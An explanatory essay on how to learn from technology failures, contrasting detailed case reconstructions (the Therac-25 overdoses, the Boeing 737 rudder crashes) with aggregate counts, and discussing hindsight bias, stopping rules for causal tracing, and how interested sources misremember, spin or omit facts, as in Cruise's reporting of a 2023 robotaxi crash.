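# Learning from technology failures: detailed case reconstructions and aggregate accounts as evidence

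## Two ways of studying a technology failure

A technology failure is an event in which a machine, structure or computer program does harm or stops working in a way its makers did not intend. Engineers, regulators and historians study these failures mainly to prevent future ones. Some work out in detail how one or a few failures happened, while others collect and summarize reports of many. The two kinds of evidence support different conclusions, and people can easily draw a conclusion from one that requires the other.

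A case reconstruction is a detailed account of how one failure came about, which an investigator builds from records, tests and witnesses. An aggregate account sums up many failures. It may be an aggregate count, which is a number, share or rate, such as crashes per million flights. Or it may be a general history, which is a narrative that draws one lesson from many failures, usually from second-hand reports. *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* (1995) contains a one-sentence general history: engineers seem to have heeded the lessons of past failures least during long periods of rapid progress, such as bridge building between the 1840s and the 1930s. This claim covers about ninety years of bridge building, and readers could check it only by going back to the individual bridges.

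Detailed case reconstructions and aggregate accounts both depend on first-hand sources, which are people or organisations that were present at the events, or records made at the time. Source interest is what a source stands to gain or lose by what it reports. A manufacturer facing a lawsuit, for example, has a large source interest. Self-presentation is the shaping of an account so that its author appears competent, blameless or candid. The choice between the two methods is the same for AI systems, except that the operator usually holds the records and the public counts of failures come mostly from news reports.

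### The Therac-25, in one line and at length

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold from late 1982. Eleven went into service, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they are known to have given six patients massive overdoses. Two men in Tyler, Texas, died of their overdoses. A man in Yakima, Washington, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications related to his overdose.

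The computer scientist Nancy Leveson and her doctoral student Clark Turner wrote the standard reconstruction, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), partly out of irritation with the short version of the story, that a software bug killed patients. They complained that most earlier accounts had blamed a software error and stopped there. The habit persisted after their article appeared, and even Philip Sarin's abstract of it attributes the overdoses "primarily" to software errors, with the manufacturer's poor practice as a further cause.

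Understanding what the line leaves out requires a rough idea of how the machine worked. For shallow tumours it used a beam of electrons, which magnets spread to a safe concentration. For deeper ones it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays. A cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays but absorbed most of them, so this mode needed about 100 times the beam current. A rotating turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a light for aiming, in which the beam was supposed to stay off. The danger was a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

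In Tyler that happened after the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electron, all within about eight seconds. During those seconds the program was setting the machine's bending magnets. It was supposed to check for edits throughout, but it checked only on the first of several passes because one routine cleared a flag too early. Another part of the program, running at the same time, detected the correction and used it to position the turntable. The beam was therefore set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, and apparently nothing in the software compared the two.

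A different fault caused the 1987 accident in Yakima. While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, the program ran a test routine several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. Any value except zero meant that the turntable's position still needed checking. But the counter was a single byte, which can't hold a value above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero, and the full beam came on with the turntable in the aiming position.

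So there were at least two bugs. Leveson and Turner could not tell which software errors were involved in the other three accidents, though an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the accident in Hamilton, Ontario, probably had the same cause as the later one in Yakima. Describing the cause as "a software bug" gets the number wrong and implies more certainty than the evidence supports.

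The larger omission is the hardware. An older AECL machine, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault as the Therac-25 in Tyler. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students started practising on it, sometimes three times a week, and that the machine then worked normally for months. After the Tyler accidents, he ran experiments and traced the problem to the students' unusual ways of editing at the console. No patient was harmed, because the Therac-20 had independent protective circuits that stopped the beam from turning on. On the Therac-25, where the same fault killed people, AECL had decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards and relied on software for much of the protection. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. Comparing the two machines is about as close to an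 experiment as this case offers, though they differed in other respects too.

AECL also repeatedly reassured the hospitals. After the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers rang back three days later to say that it could not. After the accident in Hamilton, the company suspected a faulty switch but could never make it fail. It redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the improvement was "at least five orders of magnitude", but admitted to the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause. That December, a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn, and the staff wrote to AECL. The company replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not be responsible and said there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had sent an engineer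 to Hamilton seven months earlier to investigate a radiation injury. The Yakima physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement was one reason the staff had not believed the machine had malfunctioned.

According to the Tyler physicist, AECL told him much the same in March 1986, after the first overdose there. The hospital had an independent firm check the machine for electrical faults, put it back into service on April 7, and had its second overdose on April 11. Each hospital thought its case was the only one, and the reports came together only at AECL. Leveson and Turner think that three similar incidents should have prompted an investigation by the company, and by the regulators if they knew, so even a list of three would have been useful.

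### What the reconstruction rests on

Leveson and Turner had FDA documents and internal memos, depositions from the lawsuits, letters, and material from the Canadian regulators. They looked for a second source for the more important facts where they could. They had no official inquiry to draw on because, as Leveson later pointed out in *Medical Devices*, nobody ever held one. At the start of the article they describe their documents as publicly available, but a note at the end mentions sources that are not, so an outsider cannot check everything.

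Leveson and Turner had no detailed information about how AECL developed the Therac-25 software, managed the work or controlled its quality, and inferred most of this from correspondence. One person had written the program over several years and left the company in 1986. AECL employees under oath could not describe his education or experience, and the lawsuit was settled before lawyers could question him. AECL treated the software design as proprietary, so the explanation of the Tyler fault comes from a description that AECL wrote for the FDA. In Marietta, the printout of treatment data had been switched off. In Tyler, on the day of the first overdose, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The exact doses are also unknown, and clinics that simulated the faults got widely different results.

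These gaps matter more for some findings than for others. The keystroke sequence in Tyler is well established because people repeated it and got the same malfunction. The evidence that AECL's engineering practice was poor is weaker, and Leveson and Turner qualify that judgment with "presumably".

### Four questions

Someone studying a failure like this one may want to know how it happened, whether such failures can happen at all, how often they happen, or what would prevent them. These questions are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence.

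A case reconstruction is needed to explain how a failure happened. Even a complete register of the world's radiotherapy accidents would contain six entries for the Therac-25 and probably nothing about the eight seconds or the byte that rolled over.

Cases can also show whether a failure is possible, and one repeatable case is enough to disprove a claim that it isn't. AECL's engineers had said repeatedly that the machine could not overdose a patient. After the second accident in Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. He practised until he could type fast enough to produce the malfunction at will, then measured the dose at more than 4,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). A typical single treatment is about 200 rads. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the error until Hager told him to type faster.

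A long run without trouble does not rule out a fault that appears only when someone types quickly. The Tyler machine had run for two years and treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident, and two AECL engineers who tested it for a day afterwards found nothing.

A reader who wants to know how often such failures happen needs counts, and the reconstruction is of little help. It covers six accidents on eleven machines, but a useful rate would be accidents per treatment, and Leveson and Turner do not report the total number of treatments. The six are also only the known accidents. The FDA apparently did not learn of the Marietta accident until after those in Tyler. The law at the time required manufacturers to report injuries, and Congress did not extend the requirement to hospitals until 1990. A US Government Accounting Office study cited by Leveson and Turner found that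 the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals, so the agency's files were not a reliable count of failures.

Some numbers look like frequencies but don't come from counting events. In its 1983 analysis, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion. AECL gave no justification for this figure and had left programming errors out of the calculation.

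Most people want to know what would prevent the next failure, and answering that takes both kinds of evidence. The case suggests where to put a barrier. In February 1987 AECL announced a hardware circuit that would cut the beam after a single excessive pulse, and a separate sensor to monitor the turntable's position. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985. The comparison with the Therac-20 gives good reason to think such barriers work. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote that he could not be certain every dangerous software fault had been found, but that he was confident the added safety features would prevent catastrophic results. Checking whether he was right requires a count of failures across all the modified machines in the following years.

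Counts of accidents by cause can also help engineers decide which lessons to prioritize. Leveson and Turner remark that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors, because most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as omissions and conditions that nobody planned for. Their case reconstruction gives no figures for this general claim. But if it is true, an engineer who learned from the Therac-25 to look for coding errors would be preparing for the rarer kind of accident. A reconstruction also can't show whether anyone took its advice. In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson wrote that where hardware backups were still in use, software often controlled them. It would take a survey across industries to establish how common this was.

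### The engineers' case histories and their critics

Engineers have long learned from single cases, and soil and foundation engineers have taken the practice furthest. Karl Terzaghi, a founder of soil mechanics, wrote up what he saw on construction sites in the early 1910s. The first part of *Karl Terzaghi's Notes on Construction* covers 18 projects or case studies from the United States. Ralph Peck, who represented Terzaghi on site during the building of the Chicago subway, made case histories the basis of a university course. *A Historical Perspective on Geotechnical Case Histories Courses* (Rogers, 2008) describes how the course ran at the University of Illinois from about 1956. Peck told the students what an engineer would know at the start of a job. Acting as the board of consultants, they had to ask for any other information. They argued about the case and then handed in their recommendation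 on a single page. Peck revealed what had happened on the actual job only after grading the pages, so that nobody could reason backwards from the outcome.

One of his cases, the foundations of the Zion nuclear plant, stayed in the course for over 20 years because it usually fooled the most experienced students. Peck laid the soil samples out on a table. Some of the clay contained thin layers of silt, but few students noticed them or saw why they mattered. A table of failure rates probably couldn't teach the same thing. However, the cases came from the professors' own consulting work, so the teacher was a first-hand source with a reputation at stake.

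Henry Petroski, who taught engineering and history at Duke University, defended the tradition in Faith & Leadership's *Henry Petroski*. He held that a failure "can contain all sorts of helpful information", and that even failures 2,000 years old could be instructive. Social scientists who work with statistics tend to be less impressed. The political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba, for instance, objected that with few observations and many possible causes one cannot tell which cause produced the outcome, and that a person who looks only at bad outcomes has nothing to compare them with. Peck's defence, in a 1997 interview with Rogers, was that his profession has to estimate how soil will behave from limited data, and that the judgment for this comes from experience. The two sides are partly answering different questions. The objection has little force against Hager at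 his keyboard, but a great deal against an engineer who has seen one wall fall over and goes on to explain why walls in general fall over. Peck's course was less exposed to it than it might seem, because he also taught successful jobs, such as moving a railway line onto a peat bog beside O'Hare Airport, where the line settled very little.

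## Reconstructing a single failure step by step

The Therac-25 never had an official inquiry. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) starts one within hours, and its investigators work in a fairly settled order. That order suits other failures too, with the addition of a stopping rule, which accident reports usually leave unstated:

1. Secure the records and the physical remains before anyone repairs or tidies them.
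2. Build a timeline, and use events that appear on more than one recorder to line up the clocks.
3. List the rival hypotheses, including those that the people involved would rather not consider.
4. Work out what each hypothesis predicts that the others do not.
5. Test those predictions on the actual parts, on similar parts or in a simulation.
6. Apply the counterfactual test to each supposed cause: would the failure have happened without it?
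7. Choose a stopping rule, the point at which to stop asking for earlier causes, and state it.
8. Write down what is still unknown.

In practice, investigators repeatedly return to earlier items on the list, because a test that eliminates one hypothesis often suggests another. They did so for ten years while investigating three Boeing 737 flights. United Airlines Flight 585 rolled to the right and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs on March 3, 1991, killing all 25 people on board. USAir Flight 427 rolled to the left and crashed near Pittsburgh on September 8, 1994, killing 132. On June 9, 1996, Eastwind Airlines Flight 517 suddenly rolled to the right near Richmond, Virginia, but its pilots regained control and landed. *Reconstructing Past Events* (Wang, 2020), a philosophy dissertation based on the NTSB's documents, follows the reasoning in all three investigations.

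### Records and clocks

Flight 585 hit the ground nose first at over 200 knots, and the wreckage lay in a crater 39 feet long and 9 feet deep. Investigators recorded the position of each piece as they removed it, but when they later examined a valve that controlled the rudder, they found that a spring, a spring guide and an end cap were missing. Nobody could explain why, and the investigators had to test the valve with new parts from the manufacturer.

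The flight data recorder on Flight 585 stored only five measurements: heading, altitude, airspeed, vertical acceleration and whether a pilot was pressing the microphone button. The one on Flight 427 stored 13 by Wang's count and 11 by the NTSB's. Neither stored the rudder and pedal positions that everybody later wanted, because a flight recorder, like the log of an AI system, holds only what somebody decided in advance to store.

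Each press of the microphone button showed up on both the data recorder and the cockpit voice recorder, so investigators could line up the two clocks. For Flight 427, they used the same method to match the air traffic control tapes to the recorders.

At 19:02:57 the voice recorder picked up three thumps within a second. About a second later the aircraft began to yaw (swing its nose sideways) and roll to the left. The engines became about 30 percent louder on the tape at 19:02:58 and again at 19:03:02, although their power had not changed. By 19:03:01 the nose was swinging left by at least 5 degrees a second, and at 19:03:22 the aircraft hit the ground. Aircraft make many noises, and Wang thinks investigators would probably have ignored the thumps anywhere else on the tape. But because of the timing, investigators spent about a year trying to identify the thumps.

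### Why Flight 585 went unexplained

The NTSB considered pilot error, structural failure, engine failure, faulty controls and the weather. It eliminated several by checking for the traces each would have left. An aircraft that broke up in the air would have dropped pieces along its path, but all the wreckage was at the crash site. If an engine had failed, the engine gauges would have shown different levels of thrust. The needles had dented the dials on impact, and the dents showed nearly equal thrust.

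One surviving hypothesis was a rotor, a rolling vortex of air that forms downwind of mountains. Meteorologists estimated that a typical rotor that day would have turned at 0.06 radians per second, while pilots in Boeing's simulator got into extreme difficulty only at 0.6. A rotor that strong would also have very low pressure at its centre. Since an altimeter works by measuring air pressure, the recorder should have shown a false jump of several hundred feet. It showed a steady descent and then the final plunge. A rudder fault predicts no such jump, so the reading counted against the rotor and left the rudder hypothesis alone. (The likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false, puts a number on this kind of difference.)

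The other hypothesis was a problem with the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. In the simulator, a hardover, in which the rudder goes all the way to one side and stays there, could bring the aircraft down. But the investigators found nothing that would have caused one. The yaw damper, an automatic device that smooths out small swings, could move the rudder only 3 degrees. Investigators suspected a worn part in the backup rudder unit, but tests showed that a pilot could overcome it with 35 pounds of force on the pedal. The main rudder unit was too badly damaged to test in one piece.

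The main unit contains a valve about the size of a soda can. In it, two tubes, one inside the other, slide back and forth to direct the hydraulic fluid that pushes the rudder left or right. The valve has two so that if one jams, the other can still move. In July 1992, United captain Mack Moore was checking his rudder on the ground in Chicago when a pedal jammed. Tests on his aircraft's valve showed that it could reverse, sending the rudder the opposite way from the pedal. But the reversal depended on a manufacturing defect that the valve from Flight 585 did not have, and investigators could not make that valve reverse.

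In December 1992 the NTSB declared that Flight 585 had crashed for undetermined reasons. It was only the fourth time in its history that it had failed to find a probable cause. An exceptionally strong rotor or a hardover could have caused the crash, but there was no good evidence of either. The NTSB still recommended changes to the rudder system, and it had closed its file on those recommendations by mid-August 1994, less than a month before Flight 427 crashed.

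### What the later flights added

The weather near Pittsburgh was clear with light winds, so this time investigators did not have to consider a mountain rotor. They simulated 45 failure scenarios, and only a rudder hardover was consistent with the recorded data. They also laid out the wreckage on full-scale drawings to look for signs of a bomb, a fuel tank explosion or a bird strike. A stain on the wing glowed under ultraviolet light, and they sent samples to an ornithologist, who found no trace of a bird.

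Radar showed that a Boeing 727 had passed the same spot 69 seconds earlier. To find out what its wake could do, the NTSB flew a 737 through the wake of a 727 about 150 times. The 737 rolled by 10 to 30 degrees, usually for a few seconds, and the test pilots had no trouble recovering. These flights also explained the thumps, which came from the wake striking the fuselage. On separate test flights, the engines became louder on the tape when the rudder moved fast. The best match for Flight 427 was a rapid rudder swing from 0 to 14 degrees. By the end of 1995, the investigators were confident that the wake had started the roll and that the rudder had moved quickly to the left, but they did not know whether the pilots had moved it.

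Boeing suggested that they had. In its account, the wake startled the crew, and one of them pressed the left pedal and kept it down. Boeing was also helping to run the investigation. Under the NTSB's party system, companies and unions with a stake in an accident contribute staff and expertise, and Boeing supplied the simulator and 11 of the 24 people in the group that examined the aircraft's structure. Boeing had an obvious interest in the findings, as did USAir and the pilots' union, which objected to this line of inquiry. An investigator may discount an interested party's testimony but should still consider its hypothesis, and the NTSB tested this one.

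Boeing cited research on startled people, as well as two flights on which a first officer had a seizure and his leg pushed down a rudder pedal. This was evidence that a pilot can press the wrong pedal, but it did not show that either pilot in this accident had done so. Investigators found nothing relevant in the pilots' medical or training records. A NASA scientist who sat through a simulation of the wake encounter was surprised at how gentle it was.

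Unlike the crews in both crashes, the Eastwind crew could describe how the pedals had behaved. The captain reported that the left pedal felt stiffer than normal and did not seem to respond. His first officer described him as "standing on" it while the aircraft rolled right. Boeing's representatives suggested that the yaw damper had failed and the startled pilots had exaggerated the difficulty. The NTSB put the captain back in the same aircraft and had someone trigger abrupt yaw damper faults. He recovered easily every time, and said of the resemblance to the incident, "This wasn't even close." He had a reputation to protect, but his description fitted a reversal, and at that point nobody knew how a valve without Moore's defect could reverse.

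The answer began to emerge in February 1996 at the first meeting of an advisory panel, when an outsider on the panel recalled a test from 1966. In that test, a similar valve jammed for a few seconds after engineers chilled it to minus 40 degrees and injected hot fluid. Later in 1996 the NTSB repeated the test on the unit from Flight 427. The valve worked normally at ordinary temperatures and in a simulated pump failure. It jammed only under the most extreme temperature difference, and the jam left no marks.

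Boeing's engineers then noticed in the test data that the fluid had flowed the wrong way during the jam. With the outer tube stuck far enough from its neutral position, a full push on the pedal forced the inner tube past its stop, and the rudder moved in the opposite direction. In further tests by the NTSB, a new unit, the USAir unit and the Eastwind unit could all reverse, and the USAir unit did so most easily. These results pointed to a design flaw. The discovery of the reversal is also strong evidence because it came from Boeing, the company with the most to lose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s*, more than 3,000 of these aircraft were in use in 1999, and the type otherwise had a solid record.

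In June 1997 Boeing let all the parties to the investigation feel a rudder reversal in a 737 on the ground. An NTSB participant described the pedal pushing back against his foot as "unrelenting". When the tube was stuck halfway along its travel, nobody could stop the motion by pushing harder. Switching to the backup rudder unit stopped it, but a crew would have had to understand what was happening to know to switch.

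Boeing accepted that the valve had a problem but denied that this problem had caused the crash of Flight 427. It objected that the extreme temperatures were unrealistic and that there was no evidence of a jam on that flight. In September 1997 it submitted a calculation that used the recorded heading, roll and pitch to infer the forces on the aircraft, and then used those forces to infer how the controls had moved. The calculation assumed that the crew had pressed the left pedal. This kind of calculation can show at most that a hypothesis fits the data, and a rival hypothesis may fit them too.

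In its submission, reproduced in AVweb's *USAir 427*, US Airways wrote that everyone seemed to accept that the rudder had moved fully left. Boeing, in AVweb's summary of its submission, called the recorder data inadequate to prove definitive events. In its final report, issued in March 1999, the NTSB found that the rudder had "most likely" moved opposite to the pilots' command because of a jam in the main unit, as a later NTSB letter puts it.

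In 2001 the NTSB replaced its open finding on Flight 585 with the same explanation. It could not have reached this explanation in 1992. The main rudder unit from Flight 585 was wrecked, and because this kind of jam leaves no marks, even a perfect examination might have found nothing. Investigators discovered the mechanism in a unit that survived in the tail of another aircraft, and learned how the pedals felt from the crew of a third, who lived through the incident. The case for Flight 585 is the weaker of the two because it relies on the shared design and the similar flight path, and investigators could not test that aircraft's own rudder unit in working order.

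### The counterfactual test

A factor passes the counterfactual test if the failure would not have happened without it, with everything else unchanged. Investigators can occasionally run this test almost literally. In January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington in heavy snow, stalled and hit a bridge. Investigators concluded that a frozen probe had made a gauge overstate the engines' thrust, and that there was ice and snow on the wings. They then tried these factors in a simulator, separately and together. In *An Accident of History*, the historian of science Peter Galison reports that neither low thrust nor contaminated wings alone brought the aircraft down, but the two together reproduced the crash on five simulated flights, so both factors passed the test.

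The crash of Flight 427 is harder to attribute to a single cause. If the NTSB's account is right, the crew would have corrected a routine roll had the valve not jammed. Without the wake, nobody would have pushed hard on a pedal then, but the valve could still have jammed another day. Test flights showed that at Flight 427's weight and flap setting, pilots could counter a full rudder deflection by turning the control wheel, but only above 187 knots. Flight 427 was flying at about 190 knots and began to slow down. The Eastwind aircraft was flying at 250 knots, which probably largely explains why everyone on it survived.

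Nobody knows how cold the valve on Flight 427 was, what made it jam, or what produced two "clickety-click" sounds on the tape. No instrument recorded which pedal the pilots pressed. The finding therefore needs the words "most likely", and leaving them out of a summary overstates what the NTSB concluded.

### Hindsight bias

An outcome looks more predictable to people who already know it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, students read a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the war ended. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

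Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 percent, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the estimate was 21 percent among students who did not know the result and 38 percent among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Most of these groups had been told a false outcome, so the actual history can't explain the increase. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates.

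Hindsight bias appears in accident reports as claims about what somebody should have noticed, and as lists of warnings that omit similar warnings that no accident followed. During Flight 90's take-off, the first officer looked at the instruments and said "that's not right", and some seconds later "maybe it is". The NTSB faulted the captain for not aborting. Galison points out that pilots learned to spot engine trouble by comparing the two engines' gauges, and on that day the gauges agreed. The NTSB also faulted him for not applying full power at once, because simulator pilots who did so could recover from the stall, though those pilots presumably knew to expect it.

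Anyone reading about the 737 can make the same mistake by blaming the NTSB for not solving Flight 585 in 1992, when it already had Moore's reversing valve. The evidence at the time was that a valve could reverse only if it had a defect that Flight 585's valve lacked. Ralph Peck's practice of revealing the outcome only after grading is a good protection against this mistake. An investigator can show the record up to the decisive moment to competent people who don't know the outcome, and ask them what they would do next.

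### Finding what the method looks for

Investigators can also miss a cause because their method does not cover that kind of cause. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight modelled accidents as some version of a chain of causes and effects, and they generally directed attention to people, technology, organisations and information. The paper argues that investigators then find causes of those kinds, and that organisations fix whatever the investigators found. Its evidence came from the manuals, so it does not show how differently two teams with different manuals would explain the same accident.

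Something similar happened with Flight 427. The investigators at first thought of a jam as something caused by a metal chip. Boeing put chips of various materials into a valve, and the only kind that jammed it also left a mark. The valve from Flight 427 had no mark, so a jam looked unlikely. This was a fair argument against chips, but it didn't rule out a jam caused by temperature, which apparently nobody had considered until the panel member remembered 1966. A reader can check for this error by asking whether a test eliminated a whole hypothesis or only one version of it. Another sign is that an organisation keeps finding the same few kinds of cause in its reports.

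### Where to stop

Every cause has earlier causes, so a reconstruction has to stop somewhere. Galison argues that accident investigators have two conflicting aims, to trace the many conditions without which the accident would not have happened and to settle on one decisive act or object. For Flight 90, they traced one chain of causes back to a non-regulation nozzle on a de-icing truck, which left the mixture with 18 percent glycol instead of 30 percent. They then placed the immediate responsibility on the captain.

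Someone tracing the causes of the crash of United Flight 232, which happened during landing in Iowa in 1989, could stop at even more points. A disk in the plane's tail engine burst, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems. The disk had cracked from a cavity 0.055 inches long around a flaw in the titanium. The manufacturer had switched to a better way of melting titanium just after the batch that went into this disk. United's inspectors had missed the crack when it was about half an inch long. The aircraft's designers had left the hydraulic lines exposed to flying debris. The NTSB majority named the inspection as the probable cause. Jim Burnett of the NTSB dissented, holding the engine maker, the aircraft maker and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) equally responsible.

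National interest can also decide where investigators place blame. After a French-built ATR-72 crashed in icy conditions at Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, American investigators blamed the aircraft's behaviour in ice and the French authorities' oversight, while French investigators blamed the American crew and criticised the FAA's oversight.

Galison thinks people prefer a single cause partly because it limits liability and gives engineers something definite to fix. He doubts that there is one right scale on which to explain an accident. He may be right, but a rule for where to stop tracing causes can be useful without being the only correct one, provided that the investigator states it and applies it evenly. One workable rule is to trace each chain of causes back to something that an identifiable person or organisation could have changed, given what they knew at the time. The choice of where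 to stop is arbitrary if one chain ends with an operator's mistake and another continues to a company's management, and nobody explains the difference.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause for Flight 427 traces the crash to a tube in a valve, but under the rule above, the reconstruction would go further. When the FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, Boeing told the agency that pilots could counter a sudden rudder movement by turning the control wheel. Boeing later discovered that this was untrue at lower speeds, but did not mention it in its flight manuals or alert the airlines.

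## Correcting first-hand accounts for interest and self-presentation

Boeing left something it knew about the 737 out of its flight manuals, and even a careful reader of the manuals could not have learned it. First-hand sources can deliberately omit facts, honestly misremember them, or report them accurately but with a self-flattering emphasis. These distortions often occur together, but it helps to separate them because they call for different checks. An older record can correct a bad memory. Comparing how a source explains its failures and its successes will often expose a flattering emphasis. An omission usually comes to light only when someone else has the missing information.

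### Honest misremembering

Researchers can rarely compare testimony about important events with a recording of them, but they could after the Watergate scandal. In June 1973 John Dean, the former counsel to President Richard Nixon, told a Senate committee how the White House had covered up its involvement in a burglary. His opening statement ran to 245 pages and described dozens of meetings in such detail that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". Soon afterwards the committee learned that Nixon had secretly taped conversations in the Oval Office. The psychologist Ulric Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compared Dean's testimony about two of these meetings with the transcripts.

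The earlier meeting took place on September 15, 1972, the day a grand jury indicted only seven fairly minor figures. Dean testified that Nixon began by asking him to sit down, said that his chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, had kept him posted, and praised Dean's work. Dean said he replied that he couldn't take the credit and warned that the matter might one day unravel. The transcript contains almost none of this. Dean actually predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise". Nixon did compliment him later in the meeting, for putting his fingers in the leaks, but Dean forgot that remark.

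Cross-examination did not fix the problem. When Senator Howard Baker asked for Nixon's exact words, Dean at first admitted that he couldn't recall some of them and that he had inferred Nixon's pleasure at the indictments. When Baker kept pressing, Dean said that his version of a compliment was close to the exact language, and insisted that he himself had used the word "contained", which appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser thinks the questioning may have made Dean more believable overall. Interviewers who press for exact details may therefore get details that the witness doesn't actually remember.

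Dean did much better on the first hour of a meeting on March 21, 1973, because he had spent it delivering a prepared report. He barely mentioned the rest of the meeting, after Haldeman came in. Nixon had said repeatedly that day that he could get a million dollars to pay off the burglars. Dean remembered the remark but moved it to March 13, and described Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman as he said it. The transcript for March 13 has no such remark, so even a vivid memory can be assigned to the wrong day. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) quote the passage about the chair in a review of research on memory for conversation, as an example of how detailed his testimony was.

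Dean was nevertheless right about the most important facts, that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it. Neisser called memories like Dean's "repisodic", meaning that what feels like one remembered episode stands for a series of repeated ones. An engineer's testimony that the team often worried about a sensor is probably more reliable than the same engineer's account of who said what at a particular meeting.

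Neisser's study covers two conversations and one ambitious man, and Neisser guessed that Dean reconstructed more than most people would. Nixon himself had published the transcripts used to check Dean's account, hoping they would help him. Dean's errors tended to give him a larger role and more foresight than he had shown, and Neisser allowed that Dean may have deliberately misrepresented his optimistic predictions. But what Nixon really said was just as incriminating as Dean's version, so Dean had little reason to invent it.

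### Flattering emphasis

A company's annual report usually opens with a letter to shareholders in which management explains the year's results. Auditors check that the letter does not contradict the accounts, but managers can otherwise explain the results much as they like. This makes the letters convenient for studying how organisations explain failure. *The Construction of Reality* (Hooghiemstra, 2003) reviews the research.

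James Bettman and Barton Weitz analysed 181 letters published in 1972 and 1974. Managers tended to attribute good results to lasting causes inside the company and under its control, and bad results to temporary outside causes beyond its control. In *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, Tsang (2002) repeated the study with 208 reports from Singapore and found the same general pattern.

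In 1984 Salancik and Meindl studied how 18 companies explained their results over 18 years. Companies with steady results took credit for good years and blamed the environment for bad ones. Companies with erratic results also took credit for good years, but showed no such bias when explaining bad ones. Salancik and Meindl argued that the managers of these companies had little real control and accepted blame to appear in control. Accepting responsibility can therefore also be a form of self-presentation, and a post-mortem that begins with an apology may be no more candid than one that blames outside conditions.

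Managers may show this pattern without being dishonest. They plan for success, so they naturally credit the plan when it comes and look for whatever got in the way when it doesn't. A study of 20 gas and electricity companies by Clapham and Schwenk supports this more innocent reading. Regulators watched these companies closely and could have spotted spin, which should have discouraged it, but the usual pattern appeared anyway. *The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives* (Tessarolo, Pagliarussi and Luz, 2010) provides evidence against that reading. It compared letters from 49 Brazilian companies in a bad year and a good year, and found that companies that did badly still tried to protect their image when conditions were clearly favourable and there was less to blame. Tessarolo and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small.

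There is also some evidence that companies don't use these texts to mislead. *Impression management and retrospective sense‐making in corporate narratives* examined chairmen's statements from 93 British companies and found that they did not create an impression at odds with the rest of the annual report. The explanations could still be biased, because a company can report a loss accurately and blame it on the wrong thing. A reader usually doesn't need to settle whether the bias is deliberate, because in either case the statement of what happened deserves more trust than the explanation of why.

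Walter Aerts, whose work Hooghiemstra also describes, found that companies tend to explain bad results in technical accounting terms. A letter might attribute lower profits to a decline in operating results, which is arithmetically true but doesn't identify anyone who could have prevented it. The equivalent in an engineering post-mortem is a sentence such as "an invalid configuration caused the outage", which omits the person who wrote the configuration and anyone else who may have approved it.

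### Deliberate omission

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi ran over her and stopped. The car then wrongly classified the crash as a side-impact collision and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet. According to documents reviewed by Bloomberg News, Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her, which was true but left out the dragging.

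The next day Cruise staff met officials from the San Francisco mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). More than 100 employees, including some who briefed the officials, already knew about the dragging. Cruise says its staff intended to disclose it by playing a video that would "speak for itself", and assumed that officials would then ask questions. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that transmission problems interfered with the video or kept regulators from seeing the crucial part.

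According to Luu, a blogger who condensed the later investigation report, the DMV claimed that the video it saw had ended before the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. Cruise had also filed a written report with NHTSA. The report described the crash but did not mention the second movement or the dragging, prosecutors later said in a statement quoted in Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise did mention both in a "30-Day Report" to the agency. A reader with two versions of a report from the same source should start with what the later one adds.

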